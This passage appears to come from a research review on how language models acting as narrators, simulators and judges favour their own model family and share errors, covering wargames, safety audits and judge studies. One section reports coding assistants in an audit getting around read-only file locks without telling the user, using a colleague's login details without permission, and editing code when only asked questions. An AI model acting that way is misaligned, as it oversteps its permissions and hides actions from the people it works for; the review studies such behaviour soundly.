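One of the paper's robustness tests also bears on the narrator's influence. Rivera and colleagues removed the list of past actions from the players' prompts, leaving the narrator's summaries as the players' only account of what other nations had done. The average scores of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 did not change significantly. If the summaries had been pushing GPT-3.5 towards war, its score should have risen when it had to rely on them more. With ten runs per condition, the test could have missed a moderate effect, but probably not a very large one.

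The first-day scores and the narrator's limited powers suggest that GPT-3.5 really was the most aggressive of the four chat models, though the size of its lead is much less certain. Later work has often cited the experiment for a broader conclusion. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), for example, reports that all five models were prone to sudden escalation. A same-family effect cannot explain this, because the models from other developers escalated too. A narrator that pushed every player towards conflict could explain part of it, but not the positive scores on the first day.

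As a follow-up, Rivera and colleagues suggest pausing a run just before an escalation and repeating that moment many times to see how often the model escalates. The same method could also test the narrator, with GPT-3.5 writing the day's summary for half the repeats and a model from another family writing it for the rest.

### Two later wargames

A researcher can also avoid the problem by having no narrator. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other as leaders of two nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played one game against itself, for 21 games in all. In every turn both leaders announce an intention, then secretly choose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Written rules decide the result:

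- Each action has a hidden number. The side with the higher number gains territory in proportion to the gap.
- Both sides lose forces according to how intense the fighting is, and the weaker side loses more.
- A nuclear-level action has a 5% to 15% chance of an accident, which pushes it one to three steps further up the scale.
- The game ends when one side's territorial lead reaches a set threshold, when somebody surrenders, when both choose all-out nuclear war, or when time runs out.

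None of these steps uses a language model, so no player can gain from being related to the model that makes the rulings. The rules even determine whether the other side believes a threat, which seems to need judgment. A threat to destroy the enemy's cities has a value of 850, but it counts as only 350 for territory until somebody has used a nuclear weapon. A language model acting as narrator might have rated a threat as more credible when it was written in familiar prose.

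Rules have biases too, though. In Payne's game, whoever escalates further gains territory, so a player who holds back loses it. GPT-5.2 usually held back in games without a deadline and won none of them. In games with a deadline, it escalated much more and won 75%. The models might have ranked differently under a rule that rewarded a well-timed concession. This bias is at least visible, and anyone can change the rule and run the games again. But players can only do what the list allows. A leader can't bribe a general or leak a forged letter, because the rules don't assign a number to those actions.

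*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapted Rivera and colleagues' code and kept a narrator. In each run, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 or Llama 3.1 plays all six nations in an air war lasting 14 turns, with 30 runs for each model. The study counts attacks on civilian targets and assigns each type of target a fixed number of expected deaths, such as 210 for a hospital, so the narrator cannot make a strike look more or less harmful. As in the earlier wargame, it can influence only what the players do next, through a daily summary of up to 250 words.

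On average, Llama 3.1 chose 3.47 civilian strikes per run, compared with 1.50 for GPT-4o and 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. Drinkall's description of the method does not name the model that narrated. If the narrator was still GPT-3.5, as in the original code, GPT-4o was the only player related to it, and the comparison between Llama and Gemini is safer than those involving GPT-4o. If each model narrated its own runs, the comparisons have the same weakness as those in the corruption study.

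The differences also grew as the runs went on. In the first four turns, Llama 3.1 attacked a civilian target in 6.7% of turns and GPT-4o in 0.8%. In the last five turns, the figures were 47.3% and 16.0%. Both the narrator's summaries and the players' grievances had accumulated by then, and the study has no condition that separates their effects.

### A DeepSeek model that set the scene and judged it

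The problem of a single narrator also affects safety tests, in which one model often builds a situation to see how another behaves. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) tests whether coding assistants do more than their users ask. Lim and Neo cut 100 real coding sessions partway through and had a model called the auditor continue each one. The auditor acted as the narrator, writing the user's next messages and the output of the assistant's commands. Judge models then scored what the assistant had done.

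DeepSeek V4 Flash was the auditor and all of the judges. The three assistants under test were DeepSeek V4 Pro, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Each assistant faced three situations in each of the 100 sessions, for a total of 900 audits.

This auditor had far more freedom than Rivera and colleagues' narrator. In one audit, GPT-5.6 Terra tries to edit a file and gets a read-only error. It tries to unlock the file but fails. It then finds a second form of protection, removes that too, and carries on without telling the user. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote the system's replies, and so created the obstacles Terra had to overcome. With other replies, Terra might have stopped at the first error or never met a second one.

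Each assistant misbehaved more often than the others in one situation. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most likely to use a colleague's login details without permission, which it did in 6 of 100 sessions. Terra was the most likely to get around the locked file. Kimi K3 was the most likely to treat a question as an order to change the code, which it did in 31 sessions, compared with 15 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

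Lim and Neo warn that results for DeepSeek V4 Pro "may carry a family effect that the other two targets do not". Their concern comes from a realism test in which a judge compared continued sessions with real ones. For Kimi and Terra, the judge mistook the continuation for the real session about as often as it picked the original. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the rate of such mistakes was 3 percentage points lower, and 5.5 points lower when the user only asked questions. Lim and Neo suggest that the shared family of the auditor and judge may be the reason.

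The evidence for this is thin. The 5.5-point gap was the only one of nine results more than two standard errors from zero, and one such gap in nine could easily arise by chance. When Lim and Neo cut the transcripts to equal lengths, the gap reversed to 3 points, with an uncertainty larger than that. The judge also originally found DeepSeek V4 Pro's sessions less convincing, although a judge that preferred its own family's writing might be expected to find them more convincing.

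The concern about login details is harder to dismiss. Lim and Neo found that in many runs the auditor never gave the assistant a realistic chance to find the colleague's details. If the auditor created that chance more often for DeepSeek V4 Pro, perhaps because the two models work through a task in similar ways, V4 Pro would misuse the details more often without being less trustworthy. With only 6 cases, a few extra opportunities could account for its lead. Counting how often each assistant came across the details would show whether this happened.

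A human check of the judges does not address this, because the reviewer read the same scenes that the auditor had written. Ten audits per situation are also too few to detect a small bias towards one of three assistants. The check is still good evidence that the judges recognised misconduct when it occurred. The reviewer, who did not know the judge's verdict or which assistant was involved, agreed with the judges on all 18 cases that could be decided in the login details and locked file situations.

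The audit's most striking finding is more reliable because it doesn't depend on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Lim and Neo repeated the locked-file situation with an explicit rule against editing read-only files. Terra stopped breaking the lock, while Kimi K3 still broke it in 13 of 100 sessions. Neither model comes from the auditor's developer, so any bonus the auditor gives DeepSeek models cannot explain the difference between them.

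## Judges that favour answers from their own family

Lim and Neo used DeepSeek models for every verdict, so they could not tell whether a judge from another family would have treated DeepSeek V4 Pro's sessions differently. In 2026, several teams tested for such differences between judges by giving the same text to a second judge and comparing the verdicts. Most of the judges they tested rated their own answers, or those of related models, more highly than unrelated judges did.

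These studies show how large self-preference can be and how to distinguish it from a judge correctly preferring its own better answer, but none of them tested a narrator.

### Why a judge may prefer text it can predict

Two papers from 2024 offered different explanations for this preference. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng) showed that models can recognise their own writing in tasks such as summarising news, and that they prefer it. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri) found significant self-preference in GPT-4 and suggested a cause that doesn't require a model to recognise its own writing. Judge models rated text with low *perplexity*, meaning text a model can easily predict, higher than people did.

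A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. To measure how predictable an answer is to a judge, researchers feed it the answer token by token, record the probability it gave to each token that followed, and average the natural logarithms of those probabilities. An average of −0.69 corresponds to a typical probability of one half per token, and −1.39 to one quarter. Perplexity is 1 divided by that typical probability, so it is 2 in the first case and 4 in the second.

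Self-preference could then arise even if nobody tells the judge who wrote the answer. Related models learn similar habits of wording from similar training, so when one judges another's answer, it gives high probabilities to the words. The same network produces the verdict, and it would rate text higher when that text was easy to predict.

The last step is the least certain. Predictability might raise the rating directly, or the two might share a cause. For example, if a developer trains a model to write cautious answers with headings, that training could make such answers more predictable to the model and also teach it that such answers are good.

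### Four families judging one another

*Who Judges Matters* measured favouritism and predictability in four families of open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). Each family supplied one judge and answers to 194 prompts. Every judge compared every pair of answers to the same prompt, once in each order, which produced 9,312 verdicts. No judge compared answers it had written, so any favouritism had to be towards another model in its family.

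The table gives the share of comparisons that each family's answers won, with a tie counting as half a win.

| Family that wrote the answer | Share won under its own family's judge | Average share won under the other three judges | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |

All four families did better under their own judge, by an average of 6.7 points (95% interval 5.3 to 8.4). Comparing different judges' verdicts on the same answers shows that the Qwen and Yi judges favoured their own families equally. Comparing one judge's verdicts on different families is misleading, because Qwen wrote the strongest answers and Yi the weakest, and every judge's verdicts partly reflect this. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62% and the other families' answers an average of 46%,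 which looks like a bias of 16 points, while the Yi judge gave Yi's answers slightly less than the rest, which looks like no bias.

The 6.7-point difference is slightly larger than the effect of replacing a related judge with an unrelated one, because the other three judges were not neutral. Each favoured its own family, which was the opponent in one of the three pairings in each average. If every judge adds the same bonus, m, to its own family's share, the related judge raises the share by m and each rival judge lowers it by m/3 on average. The measured difference is then 4m/3, so m is about 5 points.

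The effect was positive in every analysis, but its size varied. Without the Qwen judge, the average difference fell to 3.7 points. Across 72 combinations of prompts, judge sizes and ways of treating ties, it ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points.

The order of presentation also hid some favouritism. In 55.4% of pairs, the judge picked a different winner when the answers swapped places, and these pairs counted as ties. This stops a judge that always chooses the first answer from giving a family an advantage, but it also discards any family preference in those pairs. In the pairs with a stable winner, the average difference was 21.1 points. That figure isn't a better estimate for the whole set, because it covers only pairs on which the judges had firm preferences, and many more of these came from the Qwen judge than from the Gemma judge.

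The two numbers used above to explain perplexity are this study's results. The average log-probability was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for answers from other families, so same-family answers were about twice as predictable per token. In a regression that controlled for quality, length and general style, sharing a family with the judge raised an answer's odds of winning by about 35%. When the researchers also controlled for how predictable each answer was to the judge, the increase shrank to about 12%. The regression coefficient for shared family fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116.

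Predictability may not cause 61% of the favouritism. Something that causes both, such as a common training method, would produce the same pattern. The researchers also measured only the first 400 characters of each answer. A better test would change an answer's predictability without changing its quality. Li, Sun and colleagues came closer to this with their rewriting test, in which removing the style of the answers roughly halved the favouritism. Together, these results make it likely that wording causes much of the effect.

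### One answer, ranked by its author and by seven others

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested larger and more recent models on 620 questions that practising US doctors had submitted to a medical search service. Eight models answered each question: two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family. Each model then ranked all eight answers, including its own, from best to worst. The answers were shown in random order, without the names of the models that wrote them.

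Their main measure concerns one answer at a time:

bias = average place given by the other seven judges − place given by the author

If the other judges rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the bias is 3 places. A generous judge can't distort this measure, because every judge assigns the same eight places. The bias averaged 1.22 places (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26) and was positive for all eight models. The table's two columns of average places are derived from the published biases and from how often each judge ranked its own answer above a rival's.

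| Author | Average place given by the author | Average place given by the other seven | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

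A count of wins isn't enough to reveal bias in the weakest models. The smaller Qwen model ranked its own answer above only 18.8% of its rivals, but the other judges ranked it lower still. The measure of bias also has a limit at the top of the table. The other judges already placed Claude Opus 5 second on average, so its bias could hardly exceed one place. Its score of 0.97 is close to that maximum, so we can't conclude that it is less partial than GPT-5.6 Sol, which had far more room to move its own answer up.

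The judges also marked each answer from 0 to 5 on several criteria, and these marks sometimes conflicted with their rankings. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers 0.75 points less than other judges did, yet ranked them 2.2 places higher. A strict judge that favours its own answers would produce this pattern, because it would give every answer low marks but lower its own the least. Raw marks therefore reflect both favouritism and strictness, and a narrator's leniency can obscure a same-family effect in the same way.

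Ansari and colleagues tested how much hiding the authors' names protects against this bias. They repeated the ranking on 200 of the questions with each answer labelled with its author's name, and the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. Recognising a label therefore cannot be the main cause. Removing the marking criteria also made little difference, with a bias of 1.26 places on a sample of 100 questions.

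This experiment also bears on whether a sibling model is a safer judge than the author itself. Judges from the author's family, including the author, placed an answer 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues caution that they can't separate the sibling's preference from the author's in this figure. Their two averages do allow a rough estimate, however. Let e be the number of places by which authors raise their own answers, and s the number by which siblings raise them, both compared with the six judges from other families. If the family average weights author and sibling equally, then:

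(e + s) / 2 = 1.27

e − s/7 = 1.22

The second equation includes s because the sibling is one of the "other seven" judges in the main measure. Solving the two equations gives favouritism of about 1.4 places for the author and 1.2 for the sibling. If siblings had shown no favouritism, the family average would have been only about 0.6. Replacing a model with its sibling would therefore have removed little of the bias. Li, Sun and colleagues found that bias fell more steeply from identical models to models in the same series, so the reduction may depend on how much the two models have in common.

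### Perhaps the answers really are better

A judge that ranks its own answer first may be right. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answers above 99.4% of its rivals', but the whole panel also ranked Opus best by a wide margin. Both of the studies above control for this by comparing how different judges rank the same answer. The answer's quality is the same for every judge, so it cannot explain why the model that wrote the answer ranks it higher than the others do.

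Regression can do the same job when the data are less tidy. Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *CAREBench*, offer a compact example. Their benchmark tests whether models respond safely to requests that could put a child at risk. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 acted as judges, and all three were also among the models under test. The regression used 7,489 verdicts, each by a single judge on a single answer:

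log-odds of "unacceptable" = constant + judge's strictness + author's tendency to fail + b (only if judge and author match)

Each judge and each author has its own constant (a fixed effect), so b corresponds to the same-family effect in the earlier formula for a player's score. The estimate of b was −0.350, which means that if an unrelated judge would reject an answer half the time, the matching judge would reject it about 41% of the time.

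That bonus is small beside the largest differences between the models, so it mainly affects the order of models with similar scores. On the same scale, GPT-5.4's tendency to fail was 1.83 higher than Claude Opus 4.6's, and no judge's favouritism would hide that difference. But Gemini, Grok and Kimi were within about 0.11 of one another. If Gemini had been the only judge, its bonus of 0.35 would have put it clearly ahead of the other two, which were almost as safe.

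When judges disagree about the same answer, the model that wrote it might be the one that is right. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, may have noticed a sound recommendation in its own answer that seven other models missed. Not every judge can be right, because their rankings contradict one another, but some could be. We need an outside standard to tell, and the medical study doesn't yet have one because its review by doctors is unfinished.

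*Who Judges Matters* used human verdicts to test whether judges favour their own family because its answers are better. Two trained annotators, who did not know which models had written the answers, agreed on a verdict for 266 pairs. On the 248 of these that matched the judges' data, the same-family effect was 0.370 before adjusting for the human verdict and 0.382 after. If better answers explained the effect, the adjustment should have reduced it. The annotators agreed with each other only moderately, so they could have missed small differences in quality.

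In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected a larger set of human preferences, covering 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. They measured how much more often a judge chose an answer by itself or a related model than people and unrelated judges did. The excess was between 5.2 and 11.0 percentage points in nine of twelve pairings of a judge with a related model. The largest excess occurred when GPT-5 judged answers by the much older GPT-4.

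Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, measure the bias without human graders by comparing only answers of nearly equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro first marked every answer out of ten, and two answers counted as equal if their marks differed by no more than a quarter of a point. The researchers then recorded how often a judge chose its own answer from such a pair, and subtracted a baseline that leaves out its own answers. Among 20 models, the more capable ones were often no less biased than the others, and sometimes more so. The method's weakness is its reliance on marks from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. If they overrate answers from their own model families, some of the "equal" pairs differ in quality by more than the threshold allows.

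These checks make it unlikely that better answers explain the whole effect. The rest could arise because the judge recognises its own prose, or because the judge and its relative have learned the same idea of a good answer. Both would make a comparison of AI systems equally unfair.

### Judges that do not fit the pattern

Judges don't always favour their own answers or those of models from the same developer. In PRIMEAPE, Llama 3.3 70B was slightly biased against its own answers, by 3.2 points. GPT-4o mini favoured its own answers by 10 points, but it chose answers from GPT-4, also an OpenAI model, 7 points less often than the comparison judges and people did.

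Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026), in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, tested whether judges favour answers from models of their own paradigm, meaning models that generate text in the same way. Most language models are autoregressive, so they write one token after another. A diffusion language model starts from a block of noise and refines many positions at once. The researchers had three models of each kind answer 150 prompts and score all the answers from 1 to 10. They then compared each score with the average score the other five judges gave that answer.

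Two judges scored other models of their own paradigm lower than expected, DiffusionGemma by 0.46 points and Claude Haiku 4.5 by 0.21. The other four showed no clear preference, and the average difference across all six was −0.07, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.054). So judges do not seem to favour models that generate text in a similar way to them.

This is weaker evidence against favouritism within families, because a judge's close relative can belong to the opposite paradigm. Google made DiffusionGemma by converting a Gemma 4 model, which was also on the panel as an autoregressive judge. If DiffusionGemma favoured that model, it would raise the opposite paradigm's score and appear to dislike its own. This could explain only part of the result. Gemma was one of three autoregressive models, so DiffusionGemma would have had to favour it by about 1.4 points to produce the whole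 0.46, and no judge added more than 0.82 points to its own answers. The explanation also doesn't apply to Claude Haiku 4.5, which had no close relative on the panel.

In the same experiment, five of the six judges also showed ordinary self-preference, giving their own answers a bonus that was statistically significant for four of them. The average bonus was 0.38 points. The exception was Claude Haiku 4.5, whose bonus was close to zero.

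A study of bargaining is closer to social simulation, and is sometimes used as a reason to think that a model can judge its own output fairly. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) had models play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or refuses. Each player was assigned a greedy, fair or selfless outlook and reasoned privately before acting. GPT-4o and three of the researchers then judged whether the reasoning fitted the player's action and outlook in 162 samples, 54 each from GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek R1.

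The researchers' account of this check conflicts with their paper's abstract. In their account, both GPT-4o and the people gave GPT-4o's reasoning the highest scores, which would be no sign of favouritism. But according to the abstract, the human check found Llama 3.3 70B's reasoning the most consistent. If the abstract is correct, GPT-4o ranked itself first and people did not. Even without this conflict, the order of the models would be a crude test, because GPT-4o could come first with both and still give itself a larger lead than people did.

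GPT-4o also agreed only weakly with the people, with a correlation of 0.28. It often gave credit when the final decision fit the rules of the game, even when the reasoning behind it was incoherent. The study therefore suggests that GPT-4o judged actions more reliably than motives, but it is weaker evidence that GPT-4o was impartial.

### From judging answers to ruling on actions

A narrator also reads text written by another model, so familiar wording could influence it in the same way. Hiding which models are playing would probably not help, because a narrator usually sees only a character's name, such as Mara, and in the medical study the bias was as strong when the judges had no names. The sibling estimate also suggests that a designer who wants an unrelated narrator should choose a model from another developer rather than another one in the same range.

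But a narrator answers a different question, such as whether the harbourmaster would take Mara's bribe, and a badly written offer could still succeed. Mikhailov and colleagues found that self-preference varied with the question. It averaged 5.7 points when judges chose the better answer overall, 5.3 when they chose the more natural one, and only 1.7 when they chose the safer one. The lower figure for safety may partly reflect the material, since people saw no difference in safety in about 95% of the pairs. Still, Mikhailov and colleagues cite earlier work on grading checklists that found a similar pattern, with stronger favouritism for tone than for whether an answer followed instructions.

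On this evidence, a narrator should be most prone to self-preference when it rules on how people react. Whether a speech moves a crowd is partly a matter of taste, and the wording of the speech is part of the action, unlike in a physical question such as whether a boat with a hole in it sinks. Self-preference could also be worse when a model judges plausibility, as a narrator must, than when it judges quality, because the model may treat events as likely when their description is easy for it to predict. None of these studies tested this. A narrator from the player's model family might also accept a bad plan because it shares the player's false beliefs, which is a different problem from preferring the player's prose.

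The medical judges compared eight answers side by side, whereas a narrator usually decides whether a single attempt succeeds. The CAREBench verdicts are closer to a narrator's rulings, because each judge accepted or rejected a single answer. If a narrator had a bias of the same size, 0.35 on the log-odds scale, towards players that run on its own model, an attempt with an even chance under an unrelated narrator would succeed about 59% of the time.

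Because a narrator's rulings shape what happens next, such a bias can compound. If Mara's plan needs three such rulings in a row, its chance of working rises from 12.5% to about 20%. But other players may resent her success and act against her, so an early ruling in her favour could equally hurt her.

Ansari and colleagues also tested longer exchanges. The same eight models played doctors in 200 simulated consultations with a patient played by a Mistral model, chosen because it was unrelated to any of the doctors. The eight models then ranked the consultations after two, four, six and eight turns. The bias was between 0.53 and 0.62 places, about half as large as for single answers, and did not clearly grow with length. So judges don't seem to become more biased as they read more text from their own family. But these judges saw the consultations only afterwards and could not change what the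 patient said next, whereas a narrator's rulings affect the rest of the simulation, so its influence can accumulate even if its bias on each ruling stays the same.

A scorer that reads only the narrator's descriptions may also be less likely to favour players from its own model family. After Mara makes her offer, the narrator describes what happened in its own words, so the scorer sees the same style for every character, whichever model played them, and little of the players' own wording. Any advantage the narrator gave Mara remains, because it is already in the events. Giving the scorer the players' original messages could lead it to favour their wording again.

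Designers can also change how a narrator reaches its ruling. Yang and colleagues reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% when they had judges compare answers on one quality at a time instead of forming an overall impression. A narrator could likewise decide separately what the harbourmaster wants, what he risks and who can see him before ruling on the bribe. Concordia's narrators already work through a chain of intermediate questions, but the same model answers them all, so the same bias could affect every step.

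## Mistakes that models share

Rewriting Mara's offer in neutral words would hide which model wrote it, but it wouldn't correct a false belief she shares with the narrator.

Suppose Mara's model has her act as if mackerel keep for three days in wet sacking, when they spoil within one. She sends her catch in wet sacks to a market two days inland. The narrator makes the same mistake and rules that the fish arrive fresh, so she makes a large profit. Tomas runs on a model from another family that doesn't make this mistake, so he pays for ice and earns less than Mara, even though her fish should have spoiled.

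### How often two models give the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured shared mistakes in three sets of data. Two came from public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. Hugging Face's leaderboard had 349 models answering 12,032 questions, and Stanford University's Helm had 71 models answering 14,042. For the third, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 pairs themselves.

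Two good models agree on most questions because both are right. To exclude this kind of agreement, Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong, and counted how often the two picked the same wrong option. Helm's questions have three wrong options each, so random guessing would produce a match 33% of the time, but the average pair of models matched 60% of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have nine wrong options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing.

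Guessing is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are tempting and two unrelated people might choose the same one. The gap therefore doesn't prove that the models learned their mistakes from a common source. This hardly matters for a simulation, because Mara's fish stay fresh whether she and the narrator learned the error from the same text or arrived at it separately.

A regression separated the contributions of a shared developer, a shared architecture and accuracy. The first row below gives the expected match between two models of average accuracy with different developers and architectures, and the next three rows give the amounts added to it.

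| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated models of average accuracy | 39.8% | 60.2% |
| Same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same architecture | +7.6 points | no data |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate | +5.0 points | +13.6 points |
| Random guessing | 12.7% | 33.3% |

On Hugging Face, two average models with the same developer and architecture would give the same wrong answer on 54.0% of the questions they both get wrong. Replacing one with an unrelated model lowers this to 39.8%, which removes about a third of the excess over the rate expected from guessing. On Helm, the same replacement removes less than a tenth. Accuracy matters far more there, so a designer who upgrades both player and narrator to stronger models will see fewer mistakes, but the two models will share a larger proportion of those that remain.

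The résumé ratings are closer to a narrator's work, because they call for judgment. Kim and colleagues counted the difference between a model's rating and the human rating as the model's error. Between models of average quality from different companies, these errors had a correlation of about 0.65. The correlation was only 0.02 higher for models from the same company, which was not a statistically significant difference. The 0.65 is probably too high, because if the human rater was too harsh on a résumé, every model would appear to make the same error of being too generous.

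Models from different companies can give the same wrong answers. On Helm, Google's Text Unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both missed. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A designer who picked Palmyra to narrate for players running on Text Unicorn would have believed that the narrator was independent of the players.

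Kim and colleagues also used the strongest model from each company as a judge, counting an answer as correct if it matched the judge's own. The judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, in several cases most for models from their own company. They understated the accuracy of stronger models, because a judge marks a right answer wrong when its own answer is wrong. Mara's profit and Tomas's loss follow the same pattern. The answers were multiple choice, so a preference for familiar prose couldn't have affected the results.

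### What a change of family removes

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that shows how much a cross-family narrator can help. Let *p* be the share of false claims that the player's model accepts as true, *q* the same share for the narrator's model, and ρ the correlation between their errors. Then:

share of false claims that both accept = *pq* + ρ √(*p*(1 − *p*)) √(*q*(1 − *q*))

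The first term is the overlap two unrelated models would have by chance, and the second is the overlap that correlation adds. Changing the narrator's family is meant to lower ρ, but the new narrator may also have a different *q*.

The researchers tested 15 open models from five families on true and false claims. To compare families, they trained probes, simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity, instead of using the models' written answers. With one kind of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 for pairs within a family and 0.26 across families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted was similar, at 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another kind of probe, the shares were 8.4% and 8.9%. The share varied much more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%, than it did between same-family and cross-family pairs on average.

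An example with invented error rates and the two measured correlations shows why the gain is so small. The player accepts 20% of false claims and builds a plan on one of them. Dividing the formula by *p* gives the chance that the narrator also accepts that claim. For an equally accurate narrator from the player's model family, the chance is (0.04 + 0.36 × 0.16) / 0.20, or 49%.

| Narrator | False claims it accepts overall | ρ | Chance that it accepts the player's false belief |
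|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 20% | 0.36 | 49% |
| Another family | 20% | 0.26 | 41% |
| Another family, less accurate | 25% | 0.26 | 48% |
| Same family, more accurate | 10% | 0.36 | 32% |
| No correlation with the player | 20% | 0 | 20% |

An equally accurate narrator from another family would catch Mara's mistake somewhat more often. If it were slightly less accurate, the benefit would almost disappear, and a more accurate narrator from the same family would catch the mistake more often than either. The 21-point gap between 41% and 20% comes from errors that models share across families, so changing families doesn't remove it.

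Swapping narrators can't reveal these shared errors either. If both narrators rule that the fish stay fresh, Mara earns the same under each, and the estimated same-family effect is zero even though both rulings are wrong. The comparison can show that neither player gains from having a narrator in its own model family, but not that the simulated village behaves like a real one.

Adding more models helps less than one might expect. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) describes a test in which models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the majority vote did not always select it. For a simple fact such as how long mackerel keep, a designer can put the answer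 in code instead of letting the narrator decide it.

Where no rule is available, a designer could select a narrator by measured behaviour instead of by company. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by compressing their answers to 100 open-ended prompts. If two models' answers take up much less space compressed together than separately, the answers have a lot of structure in common. To remove the effect of length and choice of characters, the researchers repeated the compression with the characters shuffled and subtracted the result. Pairs with less structure in common shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks then tested. The link was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22 after allowing for the models' accuracy and for similarity in meaning.

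The finding also suggests that the two causes of a same-family effect, similar style and shared false beliefs, often occur together, since models that write in similar ways tend to make the same mistakes. A designer who finds such an effect could separate the causes by having an unrelated model reword every action before the narrator reads it. The rewording should reduce any advantage that comes from style but not one that comes from a shared false belief.

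### Confident errors across companies

Deciding whether a harbourmaster takes a bribe requires judgment, and models from different companies also share errors of judgment. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had several models rate essays, dialogues and answers against written criteria, then compared their ratings with human ones. Three were small language models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Two others, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, were "decision models", which choose among permitted answers and report a confidence but write no text.

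Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of material. The three language models judged these 84 items, and 242 of their 252 verdicts (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the errors were independent, the estimated rate would be 50.3%, based on how often each language model gave that answer to other items with the same criterion and human rating. The language models repeated the Decider's most confident errors in 86.5% of verdicts, against an expected 47.9%. Larger models from the same three companies repeated Jev's errors in 94.8% of verdicts and the Decider's in 79.8%.

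Some of these errors are not clear-cut. Most of the material had several human raters, and they disagreed among themselves on 62 of the 72 items there where Jev made a confident error. The raters may also have followed conventions that the written criteria left out. Some of the "errors" could therefore be defensible readings that the models share and people don't. The models are also not all independent of one another. The Decider's training code uses labels from GPT-5.6 Sol, which is from the same family as one of the three judges, and TypeSafe doesn't disclose how it trained Jev.

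Even so, a narrator from another company may make much the same assumptions about how people behave. If every model overestimates how far a sincere apology restores trust, the villagers will seem too forgiving whichever model narrates. Asking the narrator how sure it is may not help, because the language models repeated Jev's errors most often where Jev was most confident.

### Plans that succeed only inside the model

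Unlike a simulated village, the board game Diplomacy has a program that can work out the correct outcome of each turn. Seven players secretly write orders for their armies and fleets on a map of Europe, and the rules then resolve all the orders together. In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced this program with a language model that predicted the next board from the current board and one player's orders. This is close to a narrator's job, except that the model also had to guess what the other six players would do.

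Each of 500 games lasted ten phases, and the player succeeded if it finished with at least as many supply centres (the territories that support its units) as it had at the start. It succeeded 65.0% of the time under the real rules. It then played with each language model simulating the game, and the same orders were afterwards replayed under the real rules.

| Language model in place of the rules | Success inside the model | Success when replayed |
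|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 83.6% | 39.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 82.8% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 82.8% | 41.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.0% | 38.0% |

All four models made the player's plans look more successful than they were. The gap between the columns somewhat exaggerates how lenient the simulated worlds were, because a replayed plan can't adapt when the opponents do something unexpected. Comparing with the 65.0% is fairer, since the player could respond to each new board in both cases. By that comparison, three of the models overstated the player's success by about 18 points, and GPT-6 Luna did not overstate it.

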